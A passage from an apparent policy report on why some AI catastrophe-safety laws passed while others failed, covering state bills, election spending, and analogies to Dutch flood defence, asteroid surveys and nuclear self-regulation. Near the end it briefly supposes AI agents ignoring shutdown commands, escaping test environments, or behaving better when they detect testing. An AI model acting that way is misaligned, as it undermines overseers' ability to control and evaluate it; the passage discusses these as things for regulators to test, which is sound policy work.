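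After the incidents, legislation also had plenty of advocates and a ready draft. The FRONTIER Act and Lieu's bill both had their main authors among the ten House members who wrote to their leaders on 15 September, warning that Congress "may not receive another warning shot". But a ready draft saves time only if its likely supporters have already settled their main dispute, and the campaign groups one would expect to support the leading draft had opposed it since June because of preemption.

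In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognised problem and a proposal but lacked the political will. Two other technology measures made faster progress that autumn. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill introduced only in September that would protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centers. In late October, a scandal arose over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a company accused of helping China get restricted chips. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, then both supported adding chip export limits to the annual defense bill.

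Those limits were easier to pass because they were part of a bill that Congress passes every year. Rivalry with China also helped them, whereas Trump and Johnson used the same rivalry as an argument against AI safety rules. The data center bill would help people who can see the cost on their electricity bills. Congress was therefore able to act on technology that autumn, so a shortage of time does not fully explain the lack of an AI safety law.

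### What would count as evidence in 2027?

The two earlier laws suggest rough deadlines of March 2027, eight months after the break-in, and December 2027, 17 months after it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and the main draft is well developed. If Congress has passed no binding rule by the end of 2027, that will be strong evidence that AI incidents without casualties do not produce federal law.

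A new law would be harder to attribute to the incidents because the election has changed who controls Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him will take 11 Republican senators and, in a full House, as many as 31 Republican representatives. Republican votes would therefore be the most useful evidence. If members who opposed such rules before July 2026 vote for them and cite the break-ins, the incidents probably mattered. If the only new votes come from newly elected members, the election is the better explanation.

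The law's content would also help show what the incidents changed. A law close to the June draft would suggest that the break-ins at most hastened a measure already on its way. Wider incident reporting or strict rules for AI agents would suggest that the break-ins also changed what Congress wanted. A federal law that replaced the state rules with weaker ones would count against the theory, because the incidents would have led to a new statute but less protection.

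## How did some AI catastrophe rules become law?

Congress passed no rules aimed at AI catastrophes, but three American states and the European Union did. Olson's theory suggests that such rules should seldom pass, because a few rich companies bear the cost and the public has little reason to organise. Similar bills failed in California and Utah, and comparing them with the enacted laws gives some idea of why some passed and others failed.

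| Measure | Main sponsors | Developers with the main duties | Main opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Senator Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | OpenAI, start-ups, several Democrats in Congress | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Wiener | Above 10^26 operations, with yearly revenue over $500 million | Meta, OpenAI, trade groups | Signed, September 2025 |
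| RAISE Act, New York | Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores (Democrats) | As in SB 53, after amendment | Trade groups | Signed, December 2025; amended, March 2026 |
| HB 286, Utah | Representative Doug Fiefia (Republican) | As in SB 53 | The White House | Set aside, February 2026 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech (Democrats) | As in SB 53 | TechNet, over audits | Signed, July 2026 |
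| AI Act duties for general-purpose models, EU | European Parliament's negotiators | Above 10^25 operations | France, Germany and Italy | Law, 2024 |

### What the bills required and what they lost

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, was the strictest of the American bills. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A new state board would have overseen the rules.

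A year later, Wiener returned with SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. They dropped outside audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and let companies withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public.

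The maximum fine fell from $10 million in an earlier draft to $1 million. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a second.

In New York, Governor Hochul replaced the legislature's stricter bill with a near copy of SB 53, dropping the ban on releasing unsafe models. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office. The maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

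Hochul's text also changed which companies the law covers, replacing the sponsors' test of spending on computing with a test of revenue. City & State points out that AI developers can raise billions from investors while earning little, and that the spending test would have covered more Chinese companies. The revenue test may therefore exempt a developer whose model is as dangerous as any the law covers.

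Illinois kept the same basic text and added annual audits. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency sought amendments. The amendments delayed a deadline from 2027 to 2028, made clear that the law creates no civil liability, and required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees.

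Fiefia's bill in Utah resembled SB 53 but would also have required child-protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a House committee approved it without dissent. The full House never took a final vote. The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) argues against the bill in only one sentence, calling it "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda.

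The legislative log in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House set the bill aside on 5 February, a week before the date on the memo, so the memo cannot have caused this first delay. Utah Public Radio (2026) instead puts the memo a few days before the delay. The memo may still have stopped the House from returning to the bill, and officials may have objected privately before they wrote it.

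The European Parliament proposed duties for all developers of foundation models in 2023, after ChatGPT made such models famous. France, Germany and Italy wanted to rely on codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. The compromise reserved the strictest duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose one if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

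### Did determined sponsors make the difference?

Wiener fits Wilson's description of a policy entrepreneur, since he introduced another bill on the same subject within months of a veto. He and Bores both later ran for Congress on the AI safety laws they had written, so they also stood to gain personally from the work.

But Wiener sponsored both the California bill that failed and the one that became law, and Fiefia's bill failed despite having a committed sponsor. A determined sponsor may be necessary, but that does not explain why some of these bills became law and others did not.

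### Did the exemptions buy off the opposition?

All of these measures spare most companies, which should reduce the number of opponents. SB 1047 also spared most companies, and a California State Assembly analysis called its duties "not onerous" because they applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Both start-ups and large technology companies still opposed it, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

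Governor Newsom gave SB 1047's narrow coverage as a reason for vetoing it. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that a law covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He evidently did not feel bound by this objection, since the bill he signed a year later is also narrow.

Some exemptions probably helped slightly. Legislators added a revenue test to SB 53 to spare start-ups, which made it harder to present the bill as a threat to small business. But Utah's bill failed with the same thresholds, and the European duties passed with a lower computing threshold and no revenue test.

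### Did developers have to disagree?

Legislators can more easily dismiss a warning that a rule will ruin the industry if a leading developer supports the rule. Anthropic supported SB 53, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it. But developers had also disagreed about SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists OpenAI among that bill's opponents. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, endorsed it.

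In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic began on different sides. In April, Fortune (2026) described two rival bills, one backed by OpenAI and the other making developers liable for catastrophes and for serious harm to children. OpenAI's preferred bill included a liability shield. In May, OpenAI disavowed the shield and joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315 (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). SB 315 passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

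A bill therefore passed most easily when the two developers agreed. Support from at least one of them seems to matter more than whether they are split. By the time Illinois voted, both also faced similar duties in California and New York, so a third such law added little to their costs.

### Did the bills have to become weaker?

The best explanation is that these rules became law because they were weakened. In California and New York, governors rejected strict bills and signed weaker ones, which mainly lacked the earlier duties that could have stopped or delayed a product. The weaker terms also help explain why one developer, Anthropic, came to support legislation. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

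Utah is the exception, because its bill was about as mild as SB 53 and failed for political reasons. Fiefia needed a Republican legislature to oppose a Republican White House, whereas the states that passed laws had Democratic governors. Hochul presented her signature as a response to federal neglect. Republican voters did not punish Fiefia for the bill, and he beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

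None of the American bills lost a floor vote. The California Senate had approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0, so legislators hardly needed the later cuts to win votes. The serious resistance came from governors and the White House. This helps a small, wealthy group, because it has to persuade one official instead of a majority of the legislature. The official's own reasons also matter. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts, and SB 53 drew on their report, so by signing it he accepted advice he had asked for.

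A weak law can also lead to stronger ones. New York's law is stricter than California's in some respects, and Illinois then added audits. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty reports. Still, none of the three laws lets an official block a model that the developer's own safety plan allows.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Critics attribute developers' support to self-interest. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how a ban on Sunday alcohol sales benefits both Baptists, who think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who want the legal shops closed. The two groups need not cooperate, but the Baptists supply a respectable argument for a law from which the bootleggers profit.

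The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI. In its account, the Baptists are safety advocates, many of whom it accepts are sincere, and the bootleggers are established developers who want regulation to burden their challengers. Competition gives these developers a motive. The lead in AI has moved among five or six companies, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

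In its letter to California legislators, Anthropic argued that SB 53 turns practices the company already follows into law and exempts smaller companies. It also argued that without such a law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety work and disclose less. Anthropic would still gain from a law that binds its rivals, but the public would also gain if the law made those rivals safer rather than just raising their costs.

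Critics of SB 53 made the demand closest to the bootleggers'. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill left out small developers of powerful models, and mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek. The complaint may have been sincere, or the groups may have hoped that a broader bill would attract more opposition.

R Street's criticism would be more convincing if the state laws created a licensing system, because a regulator could then deny licences to newcomers. None of the laws requires official approval of a model, although New York forbids large developers to operate there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the oversight office's costs. R Street would prefer private standard-setters and insurers to government rules, but insurers have so far covered only a small part of the losses a catastrophe could cause.

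### Two networks of donors

By 2026, both sides of the argument over AI rules were spending money on elections. Much of it went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter rules, and no federal override of state laws |
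| Known large donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm ($50 million); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic (at least $40 million to an affiliated group); its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

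The spending and results come from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The largest donations are in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million of AI spending on House and Senate seats, well below the two networks' combined $117 million. Part of the gap is money spent on other races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Florida's next governor.

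Leading the Future started first, in August 2025, and copied the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake. In 2024, Fairshake helped defeat well-known critics of the industry with advertisements that mostly did not mention cryptocurrency. Brad Carson, a former congressman and co-founder of Public First, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* that his side had to engage because its opponents were trying to repeat that campaign. The industry's attempt to organise thus provoked an opponent. Olson's theory does not predict this unless somebody has enough at stake to pay for the opposition, as Anthropic did.

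### The defeat of Alex Bores

The networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second in June.

Bores's loss does not show that voters opposed AI rules. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and some of the early attacks on Bores concerned his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities. Bores's supporters outspent his attackers by almost two to one and he still lost, so the race is poor evidence that either network could buy a seat.

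Other politicians considering an AI bill may still have taken the $8 million spent against an author of the RAISE Act as a warning, whether or not the money decided the race. But the attack also lost Leading the Future some donor support. Bloomberg reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

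### Why the win rates mean little

A group can raise its win rate by giving money to candidates who would win anyway. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance, it can expect about 43 of the 48 to win, or 90%, even if its money changes no votes. Leading the Future had a slightly lower win rate than this, and it spent most of its general-election money in safe seats. Public First's lower rate might mean only that it backed more candidates who were in danger of losing.

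Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. Primaries are therefore a better place than general elections to look for the networks' influence. Counting winning candidates misses part of that influence, because Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of a candidate it opposed, which is not counted among its 41 winners.

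The national swing to the Democrats can account for most of the results in the close general-election races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers 12 competitive races that had been called by the morning after the election. The candidates favoured by AI or cryptocurrency committees lost nine of them, and all nine were Republicans. Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. Public First also supported a Republican who lost a primary in Alabama.

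The same swing helped Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican congressman in Colorado after Public First spent about $600,000 against the incumbent. Scott Wiener won a San Francisco seat that was certain to go to a Democrat. Public First backed both men, who can now promote AI legislation in Congress. Their experience differs because Rutinel's Colorado law deals with discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophes.

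To measure the donations' influence, one would compare backed candidates with similar candidates who received no help. If backed Democrats in close districts improved on their party's previous result by eight points and other Democrats there improved by seven, the money could have added about one point. Even that estimate could be too high, because donors may pick stronger candidates.

Winning seats also doesn't guarantee influence over laws, because some winners may disappoint their donors. Byron Donalds, the Florida governor-elect, came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". But blocking strict laws, the network's main aim, takes fewer allies than passing them. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

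### Would the support outlast Anthropic's money?

Anthropic resembles the member of a group in Olson's theory that gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. It could lose interest if it fell behind its rivals or if legislators proposed duties it found expensive. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to go public, and new shareholders may ask why Anthropic pays for political campaigns. A developer's position can also change quickly. OpenAI opposed California's bills in 2024 and 2025 but supported Illinois's in 2026.

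The safety side's election campaigns may depend less on Anthropic than the company's donations suggest. According to Sledge, Anthropic gave millions to Public First's nonprofit affiliate on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Such gifts can still free other donors' money for campaigning. Some campaign money also comes from other sources, including a committee funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, which spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in his primary.

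SB 53 also had broad support beyond Anthropic, its wealthiest backer. The bill's registered supporters included California's main labour federation, a union of service workers, parents' groups and dozens of AI safety organisations. These groups could probably keep lobbying state legislators without Anthropic, since a statehouse campaign costs far less than a congressional election. They would find it harder to replace the company's testimony that a developer can comply with the rules and still compete.

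A law needs less outside money once it is in force. New York's oversight office will run on fees from the companies it oversees, and the attorneys general enforce the laws in all three states. Supporters would still have to defend the state laws in Washington, where Anthropic's interests might diverge from those of its allies. Amodei has called federal preemption of state rules "too blunt", but Anthropic also said in its letter on SB 53 that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones. If Congress offered to replace the state laws with a single national standard, Anthropic might accept terms that the other supporters would reject.

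## How have governments kept paying for protection against rare disasters?

A safety law needs money and staff every year, including years without a disaster. Dutch governments have maintained their flood defences since the 1953 flood, and the US Congress has paid for searches for dangerous asteroids since the 1990s. Money for pandemic preparedness, by contrast, has tended to rise after an outbreak and fall before the next one.

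### The flood of 1953 and the right height for a dike

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through dikes across the south-western Netherlands. The flood killed 1,836 people and drove about 72,000 from their homes. Government engineers had warned that the dikes were too low, but the country was still repairing the damage of the Second World War. Three weeks after the flood, the government appointed a committee to recommend better defences. Over the next three decades, the state built most of the sea barriers the committee proposed.

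The mathematician David van Dantzig worked out for the committee how high the dikes should be. To illustrate his method with invented figures, suppose a flood would cause €50 billion of damage and has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is €50 million a year. If raising the dike by a metre makes a flood ten times less likely, it cuts the expected loss by €45 million a year. At an interest rate of 4%, that saving is worth about €1.1 billion today, so the metre is worth building if it costs less. A second metre would save only €4.5 million a year, which is worth about €110 million today.

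The best height is the one at which the next centimetre costs as much as it saves. In a simplified version of van Dantzig's formula, the best yearly chance of a flood is

p = rk / (αV)

where r is the interest rate, k is the cost of a metre of dike, V is the damage from a flood, and α measures how quickly extra height lowers the chance (2.3 if each metre cuts it tenfold). If a metre costs €1 billion, p is about 1 in 2,900. Doubling the damage halves p, so richer and more crowded areas should have higher dikes. In the most populous part of the west, engineers had to build for a water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and along the upper rivers for one of 1 in 1,250.

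Parliament put such standards into law in 1996 and replaced them in 2017 with limits on the chance of a flood itself, which depends on a dike's strength as well as its height. The new rules cap the yearly risk of death by flood at 1 in 100,000 for anyone living behind a main flood defence, according to the Delta Programme's *New flood risk management standards bill passed by House of Representatives* (2016). That is about a quarter of the average Dutch risk of dying in traffic, based on figures in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*.

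One flood could kill far more people in a city of a million than in a village of 1,000, even if both meet this limit. The law therefore sets a separate standard for each section of dike, which is stricter where a flood could kill many people or cause great economic damage. The Delta Programme's *Delta Decision on Flood Risk Management legally embedded* (2016) reports that the Senate approved the rules unanimously. Every main flood defence must comply by 2050.

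### Who pays for Dutch flood defence?

The Netherlands set up its present flood protection arrangements without a new flood to prompt them. A second committee warned in 2008 that the sea was rising, and the House of Representatives unanimously adopted the Delta Act three years later, according to Dutch Water Sector's *Dutch parliament adopts unique Delta act for protection against climate change*. The act requires a national programme of works, a fund to help pay for it and a commissioner to direct it.

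The Delta Fund has €2.1 billion in each of 2026 and 2027, according to a minister's answers to Parliament in the official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen. Each year the government adds another year to the fund's budget, which already runs to 2037 according to the Delta Programme's *What is set down in the Delta Act*. Engineers can therefore plan works that take longer than one parliamentary term to build.

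The fund's money is protected mainly by broad political agreement, which a determined majority in parliament could end. The 2008 committee wanted to finance the fund partly from the state's natural gas revenue, but most of the money comes from the infrastructure ministry's ordinary budget. Parliament also has to approve the fund's budget every year. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Begroting Deltafonds 2026* (2026) shows that parties on both the left and the far right supported the 2026 budget, which passed in March of that year.

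The Delta Commissioner cannot spend money or overrule ministers, but the law requires the cabinet to explain each year how it is taking his advice into account, which it does on the day it presents the national budget. In September 2026 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, said that spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate adaptation must at least double from just over €11 billion a year, or about 1% of GDP (DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026)).

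Water boards raise much of the rest. These regional authorities, some of which date from the Middle Ages, hold their own elections and set their own taxes. They budgeted for €4.6 billion of tax revenue in 2026, up 17% in two years, according to CBS's *Revenues water board levies; budget and actual*. About €2.5 billion of this, or roughly €140 per resident, is for dikes and water levels, and nearly all the rest is for treating sewage.

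A water board spends this money in the area that pays it, so residents pay for defences that protect their own homes. They still dislike higher bills. One board near Rotterdam will raise its taxes by an average of 10% in 2027, and the bill for a family in a €370,000 house will rise from €600 to €638. The board is also postponing some work to keep the increase down, according to Omroep Archipel's *Waterschap verhoogt belasting en stelt een deel van het werk uit* (2026).

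### Where the Dutch system falls short

The Delta Fund does not have enough money for the work planned up to 2050. The table shows three estimates, oldest first.

| Source | Cost to 2050 | Money expected | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Programme, earlier estimate | €30.8 billion | €27.4 billion | €3.4 billion |
| Delta Programme 2026 | €38 billion | €29 billion | €9 billion |
| Province of South Holland | €40 billion | €28 billion | €12 billion |

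The first two estimates come from the Delta Programme's *Delta Fund* and *Choosing, sharing and adapting*, and the last from Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*. The money available has hardly changed, while the cost has risen by almost a third. In November 2025 the government still told Parliament that the dikes were on schedule. But according to a parliamentary answer that 1848 published, it plans to wait until 2030 to decide whether meeting the 2050 deadline requires extra money. Because the deadline is so far away, each cabinet can leave part of the bill to a later one.

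Maintenance has also slipped. EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* reports that two of the country's six storm surge barriers failed to meet their legal requirements in 2025. The barrier near Rotterdam, for example, is allowed to fail to close at most once in every 100 attempts, and its control software needs replacing. The government has since set aside €18 billion for maintaining infrastructure of all kinds and cancelled many new construction projects to free up money.

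The Dutch have therefore largely overcome two of the usual obstacles. People who live behind dikes know they could be flooded, so they form a constituency for flood protection, and the legal standard sets a clear target. The fund and the commissioner only partly make up for short political terms and yearly budgets, because they make a shortfall public but do not force anyone to close it.

### The search for asteroids

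Congress took up the danger of asteroids before any had hit a modern city. One exploded over Siberia in 1908 and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest, but few people lived there. Concern grew in July 1994, when pieces of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. In March 1998, astronomers announced that a large asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, then ruled out an impact within about a day.

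Two months later, at the urging of Congress, NASA agreed to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years. An object that size could do damage worldwide. In 2005 Congress passed a law setting a harder target, which was to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. An object that size could devastate a region. The sponsors had put this target into a much larger bill on NASA's activities, so it did not have to pass on its own.

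Astronomers can estimate how close they are to these targets without having found every asteroid. If a sky survey detects 100 large asteroids and 95 of them are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. Astronomers correct this figure for asteroids that are unusually hard to see. Around 2011, a few years late, they passed the target set in 1998, and they have now found more than 95% of the kilometre-wide asteroids. They had found only about 40% of the 140-metre asteroids by the 2020 deadline, and have still found less than half.

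Money explains much of the difference. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, noted that neither the administration had requested nor Congress had provided new funds for the 2005 target. NASA's yearly budget for this work rose from about $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million by 2012. It reached $40 million in 2014, after an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured about 1,500 people. By 2019 it was $150 million, including money for a spacecraft that changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022.

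That year NASA also proposed to delay a space telescope designed to find most of the remaining 140-metre objects, because it needed the money for other missions. Congress restored part of the telescope's budget. The legal target gave the telescope's supporters a strong argument, but NASA had already missed the deadline without penalty.

Asteroid defence had almost no constituency beyond astronomers and a few members of Congress. It did not need a larger one because hardly anyone stood to lose from it and it was cheap, at $150 million a year, or less than 50 cents per American. Congress set a clear target but still budgeted for the work year by year, and for several years it did not pay for the protection it had asked for.

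### Money for pandemics rises and falls

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. Congress responded with large grants to help state and local health departments prepare for biological attacks and outbreaks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) distributes these grants, and the table shows what happened to them.

| Fiscal year | Preparedness grants | In 2023 prices |
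|---|---|---|
| 2002 | About $940 million | $1.6 billion |
| 2020 | $675 million | $795 million |
| 2023 | $735 million | $735 million |

The grants had lost half their value by the time Covid-19 arrived. Three years later they were worth slightly less than before the pandemic.

When an outbreak comes, Congress spends much larger sums. It approved about $6 billion to prepare for bird flu in 2005 and 2006, more than $7 billion for swine flu in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014. During Covid-19, health departments received tens of billions of dollars in emergency grants. In 2023 Congress took back about $27 billion of unspent Covid money as part of a deal to raise the government's debt limit. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to withdraw another $11.4 billion in grants, arguing that the pandemic was over, but a court blocked part of the withdrawal.

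Some of the fall is sensible, because mass testing is unnecessary once a disease has become less dangerous. The preparedness grants and the national stockpile of masks are better evidence of neglect. The grants are meant to prepare for the next outbreak, and when Covid-19 began, the government had still not replaced most of the roughly 85 million high-grade masks it handed out during the swine flu outbreak.

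Budget rules encourage this pattern. Congress can label outbreak money as emergency spending, which does not count against its usual limits, whereas preparedness money has to compete every year with cancer research and other popular programmes. Emergency money also comes late. In 2016 President Barack Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus, and Congress took more than seven months to approve $1.1 billion. By then mosquitoes were already spreading the virus in Florida.

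Pandemic preparedness also lacks a clear target. In October 2019 an international index ranked the United States first among 195 countries for its ability to handle an outbreak, but more than a million Americans then died of Covid-19. A legislator defending a preparedness budget cannot show that a cut would breach a legal limit, as a Dutch legislator defending flood protection can.

Congress once protected some of this money from yearly budgets, setting aside $5.6 billion in 2004 to spend over the next ten years on medicines and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Companies were reluctant to develop a product that only the government would buy unless they knew it would have the money. Congress still moved part of the fund to other programmes, and went back to yearly budgets when the ten years ended.

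The purchases gave vaccine makers a financial interest in preparedness, but a supplier's interests may not match the public's. In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that for most of the previous decade, the national stockpile had spent nearly half of its yearly budget on one company's anthrax vaccine; mask makers had no comparable contract.

Another way to avoid relying on yearly budgets is to charge the companies that benefit. Under an agreement World Health Organization members adopted in 2011, makers of flu vaccines, medicines and tests pay $28 million a year, about half the cost of the global flu surveillance network whose virus samples and data they use. The income does not depend on how recently there was a pandemic. It is also tiny compared with what governments spend after one.

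### Which designs have AI counterparts?

| Design | Example | Main weakness | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Dutch limit on the risk of death by flood | Does not provide money | No limit on risk anywhere. The FRONTIER Act would allow minimum requirements for safety plans |
| Earmarked fund | Delta Fund | Politicians still decide its size | No federal fund. CAISI depends on yearly budgets |
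| Independent official | Delta Commissioner | Can only advise | None in force. Livermore proposed a regular White House review |
| Levy | Water board taxes | Payers resist increases | Fees on large developers, enacted in New York and Illinois |
| Addition to a larger bill | Asteroid target of 2005 | May set a duty without funding it | Chip export limits, proposed for the annual defense bill |

Adding a measure to a larger bill is probably the easiest of these to copy, but opponents of AI rules can do it too. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to stop states from regulating AI by adding a provision to a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. They tried again that autumn with the defense bill and failed.

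Levies work differently for AI because nobody knows who would suffer in a catastrophe. A water board can tax the people whose homes would flood, and those people can see what they are paying for. New York and Illinois instead charge the developers who create the risk. This is arguably fairer, but a few large companies can resist a fee more easily than a million households. The money also pays for oversight rather than for vaccines or disease surveillance.

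An AI commissioner would cost little to create, and requiring the government to answer the commissioner's advice would at least make neglect harder to hide. Livermore's review would be less independent because it would come from an office that works for the president. Either would be weaker than the Dutch commissioner, who can compare the dikes with a legal standard and say how many billions are missing. Without such a standard, an AI commissioner could only offer an opinion, which a hostile government could dismiss.

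### Can a law limit a risk that nobody can measure?

The Dutch risk limit is therefore the most useful design to copy, but also the hardest. A law could forbid AI developers to raise anyone's yearly risk of death by more than 1 in 100,000, but nobody could check whether they had obeyed it. The limit would also be hard to defend in public, since it would allow about 3,400 expected American deaths a year.

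Flood odds are less certain than they look, since engineers have no 10,000-year tide record and must extrapolate from roughly a century of measurements. They are still easier to estimate than the odds of an AI catastrophe, because those measurements include many smaller storms, and storms don't strike the weakest dike on purpose, whereas a terrorist might seek out the model with the weakest safeguards. Climate change is making flood estimates less reliable, which is one reason the Dutch review their programme every six years. AI models change within months, so estimates of their risks may need more frequent review.

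Asteroids are an even easier case. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that a newly found asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3%, but within days more observations had brought it close to zero. Most of the danger from asteroids disappears this way, because nearly every object astronomers find turns out to be harmless for the next century. Testing an AI model doesn't provide similar assurance about the next model, or about what people will do with the present one.

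Legislators could instead set a standard for one part of the defences, as the Dutch do with the barrier near Rotterdam. A law might require that a command to shut down an AI agent fail no more than once in 100 attempts, or set the same limit on agents escaping from a test environment. Testers could check this without knowing the odds of a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, they would need about 300 independent trials without a failure. For 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000, which is feasible for software.

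A standard like this would also give a commissioner something definite to report on and a testing center a reason to ask for money. But the trials would mean little unless they resembled real use. An AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, a problem engineers don't face when they test a storm surge barrier.

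## When do firms have reason to police one another?

Dikes and asteroid surveys depend on public money, which governments can cut. American nuclear operators have paid for a large part of their own safety inspections since 1979, because each company could lose a great deal from an accident at another company's plant. Chemical manufacturers tried something similar a decade later, with much less success.

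### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Almost all the radioactive material stayed inside the building, but the public reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011). The commission studied nuclear power as a possible model for offshore drilling.

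A careful operator could therefore lose its investment because of a careless operator hundreds of miles away. The political scientist Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how utilities that had mostly kept to themselves united against a common threat, the unsafe plants among them. Industry leaders later told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that by April and May 1979, many in the industry had concluded that they needed a way to help one another focus on safety. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

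Devanney's *Why is INPO far more effective* gives a different reason, that the Price-Anderson Act had made the plants one another's insurers. But in 1979 an operator owed at most $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere, so the possible closure of its own plants was a much larger threat.

When the oil spill commission reported, INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members, many on loan from other utilities, and spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks studying data and writing its report. INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president read out the grades to the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a closed room, and anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

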